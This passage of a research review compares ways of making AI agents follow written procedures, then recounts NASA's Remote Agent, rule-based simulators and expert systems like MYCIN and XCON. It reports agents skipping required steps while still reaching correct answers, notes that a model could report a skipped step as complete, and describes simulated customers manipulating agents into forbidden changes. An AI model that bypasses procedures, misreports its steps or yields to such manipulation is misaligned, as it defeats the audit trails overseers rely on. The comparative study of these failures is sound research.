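A verifier that runs only when there is a database change runs too late for most telephone faults, because the agent may already have skipped part of the diagnosis. Some tasks involve no database change. Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect verifier can guarantee that an agent follows the procedure only if it runs before every action that could be the first departure from it. Their own verifier runs less often and sometimes makes mistakes, so it offers no guarantee.

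The improvement on telephone tasks required both the graph and the verifier. When the graph was only in its instructions, the agent solved 13 of 40 tasks in all four runs. It solved 14 with a verifier that had only the company's original text, and 27 with a verifier that had the graph.

An agent can skip a required step and still reach the correct final result, so two of the researchers independently listed the steps that the telephone tasks require and then agreed on their order. The agent alone reached the right result by the required steps in 17.5 percent of 160 runs, compared with 56.2 percent with the verifier. Even with the verifier, 37 percent of the runs with the right result broke the procedure somewhere, so a company that needs every case to follow the rules would still have to check the logs.

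The verifier also made the agent harder to manipulate. Simulated airline customers who made false claims to get forbidden changes succeeded in 8.7 percent of attempts with the verifier and 20 percent without it. The verifier added $0.34 to $0.56 to the cost of each task, and tasks took more than five times as long.

### A server that releases one instruction at a time

The server that Schabert and Peters built releases each step only after the model reports on the previous one, so the model can't read ahead. The model still decides which tools to call for each instruction and with what arguments. It also has to evaluate any conditions in the instructions, because the server does not choose between branches. The server relies on the model's reports, so a model could report a skipped step as complete.

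Schabert and Peters compared enforcing a procedure through software with putting the same procedure in the model's instructions. They ran 15,475 trials on 13 SOP-Bench procedures with four models, the small Ministral 3 8B and the larger DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5. In both conditions, they used procedures they had rewritten to name the exact tool for each step, state every threshold and mark requirements with words such as MUST and MAY.

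In a preliminary study with DeepSeek, rewriting the procedure raised accuracy from 61 to 83 percent when it stayed in the instructions. Releasing the rewritten steps one at a time gave 78 percent. An organisation that mainly wants more correct answers should therefore start by rewording its rules.

To measure whether a model followed the procedure, Schabert and Peters compare the set of tools that a run used, C, with the set that the case calls for, N:

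coverage = |C ∩ N| / |N|

A run counts as following the procedure if its coverage is at least 0.5. Grounded accuracy is the share of all runs that both follow the procedure and give the correct answer. Raw accuracy includes every correct answer, whether or not the run followed the procedure.

The table gives percentages, first when the procedure is in the instructions and then when the software releases it one step at a time. It leaves out one procedure, video annotation, because it has too many branches for the coverage measure.

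| Measure | Ministral | DeepSeek | GLM | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that follow the procedure | 76 → 95 | 86 → 97 | 92 → 99 | 95 → 99 |
| Runs with a correct answer but not the procedure | 4.5 → 0.3 | 3.1 → 0.2 | 2.1 → 0.2 | 2.3 → 0.2 |
| Grounded accuracy | 61.0 → 67.5 | 78.6 → 79.0 | 84.8 → 82.0 | 85.5 → 83.8 |
| Raw accuracy | 65.5 → 67.8 | 81.7 → 79.2 | 86.9 → 82.2 | 87.8 → 84.0 |
| Runs on the most common path | 53 → 58 | 65 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 74 → 79 |

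Shortcuts were most common in a procedure for verifying business customers. With the procedure in its instructions, Kimi gave 71 correct answers but bypassed the procedure in 34 of those runs. When software released the procedure one step at a time, Kimi gave 54 correct answers and bypassed the procedure in none of those runs. For a company that must be able to show it carried out its checks, step-by-step release therefore raised the number of usable correct answers from 37 to 54.

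Ministral gained 6.5 points of grounded accuracy and 2.3 points of raw accuracy, though the raw gain could be chance. Most of the gain in grounded accuracy therefore came from questions that it had already answered correctly, but without following the procedure. The larger models lost between 2.5 and 4.7 points of raw accuracy, partly because they could no longer take shortcuts.

Grounded accuracy fell most on branching procedures, because a model shown one step at a time can't take later steps into account. The average drop across the four models was 21.6 points on video classification and 14.0 points on the harder procedure for referral fraud. The biggest gains came on tasks where models had largely ignored the procedure before, such as 39.8 points on detecting spoofed traffic.

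The 0.5 threshold is loose. Suppose an agent handles the cracked kettle by calling only find_order, ship_replacement and write_to_customer. Its coverage is 3/5, or 0.6, so it counts as following the procedure even though it never checked the customer's name. It would get the same score if it shipped the replacement before looking up the order.

When Schabert and Peters required models to use every expected tool, the benefit of step-by-step release reversed for two of them. GLM fell from 87 to 84 percent and Kimi from 89 to 83 percent. This stricter result isn't reliable either, because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each case needs, and inferring the list from successful runs in one condition made the other condition look worse. There is therefore good evidence that step-by-step release stops models from bypassing a procedure, but it doesn't show that they complete every step.

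The share of runs on the most common path also needs careful interpretation, because each case ran only once in each condition. The figure therefore compares different cases and drops when they legitimately need different steps. In customer service and email sorting, it stayed between 21 and 37 percent. In linear procedures, the larger models reached 97 to 100 percent, and GLM went from six paths to one when classifying dangerous goods. Ministral became less uniform in some procedures. In video classification, it followed the procedure more often, but its number of different paths rose from 44 to 85.

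Enforcement also makes an agent repeat any mistake in the procedure. In a pilot, the customer-service procedure checked whether to escalate a case before checking whether it was already resolved. Agents given the procedure one step at a time scored 14 points lower than agents given it in their instructions. The record of each step showed where the runs went wrong, and a program that revises procedures swapped the order of the two checks within a minute, which cut the gap to 4 points.

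The warehouse procedure, which the researchers excluded from the main comparison, had a faulty tool. The tool decided whether a barcode matched by checking if the order number was even, and it was wrong in 62 of 150 cases. DeepSeek scored 45 percent with step-by-step release, which made it use the tool. It scored 57 percent with the procedure in its instructions, because it skipped the tool and read the match from the input data. Anyone who looked only at the higher score would have missed the fault. The same fault may explain part of Claude 4 Opus's low score on this apparently easy procedure.

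Step-by-step release cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much per run and took 2.2 to 2.8 times as long, because the program sent the accumulated conversation to the model again at every step. Even so, Kimi cost about 3.5 times as much per grounded answer as Ministral with step-by-step release.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of enforcement. Models in the step-by-step condition also received shorter instructions and extra guidance, such as to treat an empty tool result as success. In addition, the researchers had corrected the procedures using records that only this condition produces, and those records came from the same tasks they later used for the evaluation.

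### One permitted tool in each state

Dhage also removes the model's choice of tool. A controller moves through a fixed sequence of states, such as loading data, validating it, calculating and reporting. In each state, the controller permits only one tool, which the model must call. It then checks the form of the output and allows a limited number of retries before halting the run.

One of Dhage's two tasks is to calculate expected losses on twelve loans, four of them deliberately invalid. The other is to classify ten contract clauses by keyword. The table shows how many of 100 runs produced a complete record that exactly matched the most common one.

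| Task | Model | No controller | Controller | Controller and fixed plan format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Qwen-2.5-7B | 91 | 93 | 98 |
| Contract | Qwen-2.5-7B | 79 | 68 | 100 |
| Loans | Gemma-3-27B | 42 | 55 | 100 |
| Contract | Gemma-3-27B | 56 | 38 | 100 |

The first version of the controller made the records significantly more alike in one of the four rows and significantly less alike in two. The cause was again the wording of the model's plan, because two records counted as different if one plan said "load_document" and the other said "Load Document", even when the actions were the same.

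The second version requires the plan as a list of states and tools, and the software rejects any plan that does not match the controller's own sequence. It then logs a standard version of the plan instead of the model's text. Because only one plan is accepted and it is always logged the same way, the rise to between 98 and 100 percent comes largely from a change in what the experiment measures. The two runs missing from the first row failed because the model did not call the required tool.

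These results provide little evidence about harder work. Each task has one correct order of steps and one correct answer, and an ordinary program could do both tasks without a language model. The controller never had to choose between branches, and neither task required judgement. The experiment's diagnosis is still useful, because a single reproducibility score had made the controller look harmful when the actions were already steady.

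The controller with the fixed plan format used 15 to 17 percent fewer tokens than the agent without a controller. With this controller, Qwen finished 14 to 25 percent sooner, but Gemma took 41 to 47 percent longer, possibly because the software rejected more of Gemma's plans.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, offer a way to decide which differences matter. They compare two results, y and y′, only by the properties that later steps use, written π:

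y ≡ y′ if and only if π(y) = π(y′)

Two letters to the kettle customer are equivalent if they contain the same decision and the shop needs nothing else from them, but refunds of $60 and $600 are not equivalent. By this test, the plans in Dhage's experiment were equivalent, because their wording did not affect the steps that followed. Mandl and colleagues would let a model work in any way, but a fixed check would decide whether its result may take effect. The check may have to come before an irreversible action, such as sending a confidential letter.

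### Programs that call a model for subtasks

A program can also run the whole procedure and call the model only where a step needs language or judgement. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at the Chinese company Alibaba. An expert writes the procedure as source code, including every branch and condition. The code always determines which step comes next, and the model only handles tasks within a step, such as summarising an error log or picking a restaurant from a list.

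Qiu and colleagues tested this on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of 1,000 requests for travel itineraries. A plan passes if it meets both the traveller's requirements and common-sense rules, such as returning to the starting city. All three systems they compared used Claude Sonnet 4. The program produced passing plans for 35.6 percent of the requests, compared with 18.0 percent for ATLAS, a system of several cooperating agents, and 10.4 percent for an agent that controlled its own steps with ReAct.

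The results for single rules show the effect of enforcement more directly. The program never broke the rule against visiting a restaurant twice, because it removes used restaurants from the list before the model chooses. ReAct broke this rule 156 times and ATLAS 20 times. But the experts had put less effort into coding the traveller's explicit requirements, such as the budget, and the program violated those 336 times, compared with 265 for ATLAS.

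To test whether the program won only because it contained more knowledge about travel, Qiu and colleagues gave the other systems all its rules as text and compared them with the program on 100 requests. ATLAS scored 24.5 and the program 37.2, which suggests that the program's advantage came partly from enforcing the rules.

The paper's figures are hard to reconcile. It defines this score as the average share of rules satisfied, and by that definition the program would score about 71 on the full benchmark. It also reports only 11 violations of common-sense rules in 1,000 plans, although 54 percent of the plans satisfied all of those rules. The direction of the result is plausible, but the exact margins are doubtful.

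Alibaba reports fewer errors in two of its programs after adding enforced rules. One program diagnoses servers that run out of memory. Copying a server's memory briefly freezes it, so the program blocks this step while the server is still handling customer traffic. Alibaba had about six such incidents per quarter before it added the check and none afterwards. The other program handles crash reports from a phone app. When it can't match a crash to a place in the source code, it sends the case to a person rather than letting the model guess who is responsible. This and a similar check cut the share of false reports from about 30 to 8 percent. These are the company's own before-and-after figures, without a comparison group.

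Software can make a language model go through the same stages every time without making its answer predictable. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that assigns customs codes to goods in six stages. The program quotes the tariff notes behind each decision, so a customs officer can check it stage by stage. With the large model Qwen3.6-plus, its first choice of six-digit code was correct for 64 percent of products. When the researchers ran the same stages with a smaller Qwen model, the code matched the larger model's in only 77 percent of cases.

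Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, make the general argument for having software enforce the procedure. If a model has to fetch and summarise eight web pages, it may fetch the first one twice, forget the fifth or stop too early. A better model makes such errors less often but can't rule them out. A three-line loop in an ordinary programming language visits each page exactly once.

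Their own design is less strict than Alibaba's. The program may ask the model which stage should come next and follow its answer, and functions may call other functions that nobody listed beforehand. An expert can still limit the number of steps and the available branches, but the next step is uncertain wherever the program follows a model's answer.

Qi and colleagues report a success rate of 86.8 percent on three parts of OSWorld, a benchmark for operating a computer, with at most 15 steps per task. The best earlier system reached 80.4 percent with up to 100 steps. They took the other systems' scores from a public leaderboard and did not test a version of their agent in which the model controls the loop, so the gain could come from other parts of the system. They also don't report how consistent repeated runs were.

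### Programs that a model writes once

In the strictest design, a model writes the code for a procedure but does not control its execution. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a person specifies the procedure and a model writes a function of 20 to 50 lines inside a tested template. Software checks the function for security flaws and for syntax and type errors, runs it on test cases, and compares its outputs with known answers. If the function passes, it runs without a model, or with model calls whose purpose and output format are fixed in advance. The lead authors work at XY.AI Labs, a company that sells such systems.

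The first test used 400 requests that require choosing a function and filling in its arguments. The programs completed 384 correctly, and the comparison with known answers caught the other 16 before deployment. That safeguard works only if correct answers already exist for the cases that matter. The finished programs produced the same output every time, while direct calls to Claude Opus 4.5, even at a temperature of zero, did so 95 percent of the time.

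Writing a program took 9,600 tokens once, and a direct model call took 552 tokens per request. The program therefore becomes cheaper after

9,600 / 552 ≈ 17 requests.

It also answered in 4.5 milliseconds, while the model took two seconds. These advantages depend on having many structured requests that all need the same procedure.

One test used 5,680 invoices from hundreds of suppliers, many of them badly scanned. A program with fixed text patterns and no model extracted only 20.3 percent of the key fields correctly. A program that called a model for each extraction reached 80.0 percent, the same as the model on its own, and did better on the individual lines of the invoice (80.4 percent against 74.5). Its median time was less than half that of the model on its own, but about one invoice in ten needed retries, which raised the average time above ten seconds.

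A generated program can be fully inspected, but it is not always easy to read. Trooskens and colleagues counted the independent paths through the code, a standard measure of complexity, and found an average of 23.8, compared with about 8 for code written by people. An auditor can be sure that the program will treat the same input the same way, but must follow more branches to find out what it will do.

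In the paper's example of a health insurer, the remaining uncertainty is in how the model reads a doctor's notes. The model fills in four facts from the notes, including whether the patient has type 2 diabetes. Fixed code then approves the drug for every patient recorded as having that diagnosis and logs the reason. If a blood-sugar value is impossible, the code sends it to a person for review. But if the model wrongly records a diagnosis of diabetes, the entry still has the right format, so the code follows its rule and approves the drug.

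## The record of hierarchical planners and rule-based agents in use

The experiments with enforced procedures ended once the researchers had their scores. A deployed agent also depends on the data staff load into it, the software that carries out its plans and the people who watch it. Engineers documented one such agent, NASA's Remote Agent, almost hour by hour. Most of the others are known mainly from their builders' descriptions.

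### A spacecraft that made its own plans

Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1 for a total of little more than a day, in two runs between 17 and 21 May 1999. Operators usually send a spacecraft a list of instructions with exact times, which they have checked against every known constraint. Remote Agent's operators gave it goals instead. *Remote Agent Experiment DS1 Technology Validation Report*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, gives the example of photographing certain asteroids over the next week while running the engine 90 percent of the time.

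Three programs turned such goals into commands:

- The planner started with an incomplete plan and added whatever the engineers' written constraints required. For example, the camera must point at an asteroid to photograph it, so a photograph requires a turn. When the additions conflicted, it revised earlier choices, as SHOP2 does.
- The executive broke each planned activity down into commands and checked that they worked. Its goals were states to maintain, such as "keep this device on from time X to time Y". If the device went off in that period, the executive turned it on again.
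- The diagnosis program, Livingstone, compared the commands and sensor readings with written models of the spacecraft's parts. It worked out which combination of working and broken parts could explain the readings, and then suggested a repair.

Remote Agent's planner worked from constraints between activities, and its executive did most of the breaking down of tasks while the plan was running, so it was not a pure HTN planner. But people had written down all the knowledge it used, in a form that other engineers could inspect.

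In one of the flight's simulated faults, engineers made the camera's switch appear stuck. The plan called for the executive to turn the camera off after a series of photographs. When the command failed, the executive abandoned the plan, and the planner produced a new one that left the camera on. *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, a public account from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes the order of fallbacks. The executive first tries a quick repair, such as turning a device off and on again, and then requests a new plan. If the problem is too serious for that, the software stops and waits for help from Earth.

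The engineers also limited the damage the software could do. It controlled only some of the spacecraft's systems, including the ion engine, the camera and the steering. A single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection, could switch the software off.

### What the team could and could not predict

Bernard and colleagues argue that people can predict Remote Agent's behaviour "within an envelope", as they can with the conventional software that keeps a spacecraft pointing in the right direction. To help with this, the team ran an identical copy of the planner on the ground, using data from the spacecraft, and issued a file of expected events so that the right specialists would be at their desks. The mission's staff trusted the planner least of Remote Agent's three programs, and the copy helped to reassure them.

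The first plan of the flight tested this arrangement. The planner backtracked far more often than it had in a ground test the day before, under what the team believed were the same conditions. It still produced a correct plan, but even people who knew every constraint had reason to worry until the team found the cause. The file of asteroid targets on the spacecraft differed from the one on the ground, so the planner had solved a slightly different problem. Running a copy of an agent can predict the agent's behaviour only if the copy has the same data.

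Bernard and colleagues reasonably take the episode as evidence that the planner could cope with late changes to its goals. But they concede elsewhere that no method existed to characterise how Remote Agent would behave in novel situations, which made it hard to specify the limits within which it would act correctly. Different parts of the written model could interact unexpectedly, for instance because the people who wrote them had made conflicting, unstated assumptions.

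The team's confidence rested on extensive testing before the flight. Between April 1997 and April 1999, developers and testers filed 580 problem reports, 233 of them about the planner. About 45 percent of those 233 concerned the planner's model of the spacecraft, and less than 10 percent concerned the search program that used it. The formal count leaves out many faults that developers fixed along the way. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, mention more than 800 bugs found and resolved in six months on the simplest test computers alone.

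In the last months, most of the planner's new problems were cases where it worked correctly but ran out of time before finding a plan. The testers had assumed that turning the spacecraft took at most 20 minutes, but some turns took over an hour. The mission team had also asked for a two-day experiment instead of a six-day one, which removed the slack between activities, so the planner had to revise its choices more often.

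Some of these failures were hard to find by testing. One depended on a combination of three values: the time the engine needed to start, the time left until the next chance to photograph asteroids, and the length of a particular turn. The test generator covered every pair of values but not every combination of three.

The planner might have to start again at any of the 172,800 seconds in two days, which was too many for the team to test. The engineers used their knowledge of the model to find 25 times at which the shape of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near or between them. The tests uncovered two new bugs and indicated that the planner would fail at about 0.5 percent of possible starting times, or roughly 14 minutes in two days. The team prepared a procedure for that case. A team with only a trained network to examine would have had no comparable way to choose those 25 times.

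### The deadlock

The two-day run began at 11:04 on Monday morning, California time. At about seven on Tuesday morning, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine as planned. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger and the software was still running, but the plan had stopped advancing. The ground team used the executive's low-level commands to collect information, ended the run, and found the fault by late afternoon.

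Two tasks inside the executive were waiting for each other. Each event had a counter, so that a task could check whether anything had happened while it was busy. If the counter had not changed, the task went to sleep until the next event. The fault lay in the short gap between checking and sleeping:

| Moment | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the counter, finds nothing new and decides to sleep | |
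| 2 | | Signals an event, which raises the counter but wakes nobody |
| 3 | Goes to sleep and waits for the next event | |
| 4 | | Waits for a signal that the first task sends only after it wakes |

The first task would have detected the event on the counter if it had come slightly earlier, or been woken by it if it had come slightly later. Nayak and colleagues report that the deadlock had never occurred in thousands of such races on the ground.

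The plan was correct, and no one found an error in the models behind it. Remote Agent failed to issue the next permitted command, which broke no limit on what it was allowed to do because it issued no forbidden command. A proof that an agent will only carry out listed sequences would not have ruled this out, since an agent that stops halfway through a sequence has done nothing outside the list. In the refund example, such an agent could take back the kettle and never send a new one.

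Formal analysis had already found the same error in another part of the executive. In April and May 1997, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center examined some of the executive's core functions with SPIN, a program that explores every order in which simultaneous tasks can take their steps. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe five errors from that work in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. Four could make tasks interfere with each other, and the fifth only wasted time. One of the four was in a task that monitored the conditions other tasks relied on. That task also checked a counter and then went to sleep, and it could miss an event between those two steps.

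Havelund and colleagues suggested that the check and the sleep should form a critical section, a stretch of code that no other task can interrupt. But after the 1997 analysis ended, the engineers wrote new code without this protection, and that code failed in flight. Havelund's group had wanted to evaluate the method, and had neither the task nor the resources to check the whole executive. It spent about twelve person-weeks turning some 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model that SPIN could handle. Each check then took between half a second and 20 seconds.

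After the flight, the group tested whether its tools could have caught the deadlock. It received the source code on a Friday without being told where the error was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and the rest then modelled those lines without being told what the others suspected. By Sunday morning, the model checker had found the deadlock.

The test was not quite blind, because the group knew that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process, and members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997. The exercise shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion about a small piece of code, but not that it would have found the error unaided in the whole executive. Still, the exercise exposed in a weekend an error that more than 300 hours of system testing on the flight testbed had missed, because tests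 only sample the possible timings.

### The second run and the 100 percent

The team wrote a fix for the deadlock, but the mission's managers refused to install it because it had not been tested enough. Their caution was reasonable, since any repair changes a program that has already passed its tests. In the months before the flight, a review board had turned down 18 of 66 requested changes to Remote Agent, including six of the last ten. The board often preferred to keep a known bug and avoid the situations that would trigger it.

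The managers did accept a new six-hour plan of work, which the team had designed and tested overnight. It ran on Friday with the faulty code still in place and a procedure ready in case the deadlock returned. This time a message about the state of the ion engine was lost before it reached Remote Agent. The software's estimate of the engine's state no longer matched the actual state, so the executive stopped the start-up sequence, which Nayak and colleagues consider the correct response to the information it had. The mismatch was harmless, and the run continued. Bernard and colleagues never established why the message disappeared, but they note that repeating such messages at intervals would have prevented the problem.

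Remote Agent had met about 70 percent of its objectives after its first run and all of them after its second. The thirteen objectives were capabilities to demonstrate, such as making a plan on board or replanning after a failure, and most of the failures were simulated. The percentages are therefore not success rates, and an agent can demonstrate every capability and still be unreliable in daily use. Remote Agent's builders also watched it around the clock, which few organisations would do for an agent meant to save them work.

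JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* gives the software much of the credit for the diagnosis and presents the deadlock almost as a demonstration of the software's strength. The technical accounts mainly credit telemetry and the engineers who queried the executive. The software had sent a record of every message between its parts, so the team could see at once that the plan had stopped and could rule out a cancelled plan or a single missing command. On this evidence, Remote Agent was much easier to audit than to predict. Nobody foresaw the deadlock, but the team explained it within a working day.

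### Simulated pilots and malfunction procedures

Failures do less harm in military simulations, and rule-based agents have been used there for longer. TacAir-Soar controls simulated aircraft so that people can train or hold exercises without a human pilot in every cockpit. It came out of a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and took part in the agency's large 1997 exercise, STOW-97. According to *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation*, it can fly most of the US military's fixed-wing missions. In flight, it breaks goals down into smaller ones, coordinates with people and other simulated aircraft, and accepts new orders.

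Many rules can apply at once in such a system, so a simulated pilot's behaviour depends on the combination of rules the situation triggers. An instructor who knows military doctrine can predict the general course of a mission, because the rules encode that doctrine. The next turn in a dogfight is harder to predict, and being able to predict it may even be undesirable in training, since a trainee who can foresee every move learns little about real opponents. If a mission goes wrong, a controller can give the simulated pilot a new order, much as they would a human pilot.

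Michael Georgeff and his colleagues developed the Procedural Reasoning System at SRI International in the 1980s. They encoded NASA's existing written instructions for handling malfunctions in the small jets that turn and position the Space Shuttle. The system matched incoming readings to the conditions of its procedures, started the ones that applied and could interrupt them for something more urgent.

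Flight controllers were well placed to predict the system's actions because the steps came from their own manuals. They could not know exactly when it would switch procedures, since that depended on the order in which the readings arrived. Like the agents that de Silva contrasts with planners, the system did not work out a complete plan before acting, so the controllers had none to review. The researchers tested it on simulated faults, so a wrong decision could not harm a crew.

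### Card games and computer opponents

Bridge Baron, a commercial bridge program, won the computer world championship in 1997 with the help of HTN planning. Its methods described recognised ways of playing a hand, such as the finesse, in which a player tries to win a trick with a card that is not the highest one left. Because the planner considered only these techniques, it examined far fewer lines of play than a program that tries every legal card.

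An expert who knew the program's methods and could see its cards would have had a good idea of what it might try, but an opponent, who could see only some of those cards, would have found its play much harder to predict. When a plan failed, the program lost tricks, and its programmers could improve the methods before the next version.

The planner in Bridge Baron was related to SHOP and came from the same group at the University of Maryland. SHOP was used in HICAP, a US Naval Research Laboratory prototype for planning the evacuation of civilians. Military planners could edit HICAP's list of tasks and choose between ways of carrying them out, so they could see and correct a mistake in the plan before anyone acted on it. The pilots in Sarter and Woods's study rarely had that opportunity.

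HTN planning later spread to video games. In *Killzone 2*, a shooting game from 2009, it controls the computer opponents in multiplayer matches. Each bot plans its own actions under orders from a program that directs its squad, and replans when the situation changes. Designers can trace a bot's odd behaviour to the method that produced it and rewrite that method, but players see only what the bot does. Nobody intervenes during a match, because the worst outcome is a dull game.

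### Driving moves to learned policies

Driving software has come to rely less on written decision rules. Tesla's driver-assistance software used hand-written code to decide how to drive on city streets until early 2024, when the company replaced most of that code with a neural network trained on video of people driving. The driver still has to watch the road and take over when the car makes a mistake. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into reports that Teslas using the software had run red lights or entered lanes for oncoming traffic.

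Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, also relies heavily on learned models. In December 2025, it issued a software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. A Texas school district had reported violations recorded by its bus cameras. The traffic rule about stopping for school buses can be written in a sentence or two, and most people would have predicted that a driverless taxi would obey it.

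An outsider can't tell from the car's behaviour whether such software fails to recognise the bus or recognises it and makes the wrong decision. An engineer could check a written decision rule for the second fault, but not for the first.

Sutton's essay would lead one to expect this change. The change does not show that learned driving is safer than the best rule-based driving would be by now, and rule-based planners still do well in the nuPlan simulator. The companies also changed their sensors, computers and training data over the same years, so comparing accident figures from before and after the switch would not isolate its effect.

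### Why the records do not rank the two approaches

Remote Agent's single deadlock cannot be fairly compared with the traffic violations of learned driving software. Remote Agent flew for about a day through empty space, on a plan of work its builders had designed to avoid the planner's known weaknesses, while driving software meets pedestrians, roadworks and other drivers every day. The units also differ, since the spacecraft team counted objectives, a bridge tournament counts tricks and a road regulator counts violations.

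The written systems that people still discuss are also skewed towards successes, because teams publish accounts of planners that flew or won championships, while a company that abandons its method library after a year seldom writes about it. Most of the accounts come from the builders. Remote Agent's builders were unusually frank about their bugs, but they also wanted future missions to adopt the technology. By contrast, learned driving software operates on public roads, where regulators, bus cameras and other drivers record its mistakes whether or not the company discloses them.

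Nobody ran a learned policy on any of these jobs at the same time. Deep Space 1 had a 20-megahertz processor, and Remote Agent could use at most 45 percent of it and 32 megabytes of memory, so a current neural policy would not have fitted on board. A fair comparison today would give both kinds of agent the same simulated spacecraft and faults, including lost messages and badly timed events, and would count every human intervention. Remote Agent's score would have stayed at about 70 percent if engineers had not restarted the work that week.

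## What written procedures cost when conditions change

Unlike Remote Agent, most written procedures stay in use for years, often after their authors have moved on, and are applied to situations the authors never considered. An agent is brittle if its performance drops sharply in situations its author or training data didn't cover. The refund library can fail this way for at least three reasons.

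| Cause | Example | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| No method covers the situation | A guest leaves out the order number | Reports that it has no plan |
| The author left a condition unstated | The manufacturer has recalled the kettle as a fire hazard | Ships another one |
| The world has changed since the author wrote the library | The shop shortens its return period to 14 days, but nobody edits the methods | Pays a refund on day 20 |

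The guest's request causes a loud failure, meaning the software signals the problem when it happens. The recalled kettle and the late refund are silent failures. In both cases, every precondition holds, the plan is valid, and the log looks like that of any other ticket. The planner can't report a missing condition because it can only check against the library. A clerk would probably hesitate to send out a recalled kettle even if no rule forbade it.

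### How small gaps add up

Suppose a procedure has 50 steps, and at each step the author has covered 99 percent of the situations that arise. If the gaps at different steps are independent, the probability that a run meets none of them is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

About four runs in ten therefore reach a situation the procedure does not cover. To cover 99 percent of runs from start to finish, the procedure would need to cover about 99.98 percent of steps, leaving one gap in every 5,000.

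A learned agent that takes the right action with probability 0.99 at each step would also complete only about 60 percent of its runs without an error, so this calculation gives no reason to prefer either kind of agent.

A gap in a library of written procedures affects every request of the same type until the author adds a method, which then covers them all. A learned agent that fails a request may succeed on a second attempt or correct its mistake later in the run, but an engineer can't permanently remove the error by editing one line.

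Gaps in real procedures also tend to occur together. A guest who leaves out the order number may cause trouble at several steps, while a regular customer causes none. The share of trouble-free runs can then be well above 60 percent.

### Missing common sense in MYCIN

MYCIN was an expert system (a program built from specialists' rules) that advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked about the patient's symptoms and laboratory tests, recommended antibiotics and could explain its reasoning. When physicians used it as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists. But McCarthy (1984) points out in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* that it usually could not detect when a case was outside its scope.

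If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were over. A physician would know that the diarrhoea needs treatment too.

Closing this gap would have taken more than one new rule. MYCIN's rules referred to bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but had no terms for illness or death. To make the program compare how fast a drug works with how fast a disease kills, an author would first have had to add new kinds of facts. McCarthy calls such programs "brittle" partly because they are hard to extend in this way.

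MYCIN's failures with new bacteria were easy to notice. Researchers came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and it responded to names missing from its records with "unrecognized response". That was inconvenient, but the physician at least knew to look elsewhere.

Cholera was outside the program's field, so the example doesn't count against its scores within that field. But it shows that restricting a program to a narrow field protects users only if something checks whether each case belongs there. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes the same weakness in other single-task programs, whose explicit rules often did not specify the limits of the knowledge they contained.

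MYCIN never went into regular use. Some experts told McCarthy it could be sold to doctors if someone kept its database up to date, while others thought it far from usable because it had no way to detect cases beyond its limits. McCarthy suspected that the second group underestimated doctors. Current language models are trained on a great many medical texts and would very probably mention fluids for a cholera patient. That closes much of this particular gap, although nobody can list the gaps that remain.

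### The upkeep of XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, used a rule-based program called XCON to work out which components each customer's order needed and how they fitted together. The first version, delivered in 1980, had about 750 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that the program had grown to 6,200 rules within seven years, and that about half of them changed every year.

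Roughly 3,100 of XCON's rules changed each year, or about twelve every working day. Wright (1993) cites a similar estimate from DEC, that 40 to 50 percent of the program's product knowledge changed annually. Each change could affect other rules, and Wright considers the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback of the rule-based approach. XCON still performed satisfactorily in 1987, but it had become so hard to change that DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the program in it.

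Even with all this maintenance, XCON was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year by 1986, according to the university lecture page *Configuration with R1/XCon*. It had by then processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy. DEC had previously tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job. A brittle set of rules can therefore be well worth its maintenance costs if a company has enough orders.

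Much of this maintenance was needed because DEC's products kept changing, and a learned system would have needed some updating too. The training data for a policy trained on last year's orders includes no examples of a cabinet that DEC introduced this year. A language-model agent might be able to handle the cabinet using its data sheet, but someone still has to write and check that sheet. However, a data sheet describes only one product, while XCON's maintainers also had to work out how each new rule would interact with thousands of others.

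### Nuclear operators with incomplete procedures

People who follow written procedures often fill the gaps themselves, which makes the procedures look more complete than they are. Nuclear power plant operators are a good test of this, because in an emergency they have to follow highly prescriptive instructions step by step. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) observed up to eleven crews from each of two plants handling two emergencies on training simulators, for a total of 38 cases.

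In one scenario, reactor coolant leaked into the system that removes residual heat after a shutdown, and from there into another cooling system. The plant had a procedure for isolating the first leak. Crews following the general leak procedure could reach it only at a step where they checked for radiation in a neighbouring building. The researchers timed the accident so that the radiation appeared after the crews had passed that step, and no rule allowed them to return to it.

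Eight of the nine crews had no permitted route to the instructions they needed. Six had reached the step too early, and two had moved to a different procedure before they got to it. An HTN planner at the same step would have found the precondition false and taken the other branch, as its author had written.

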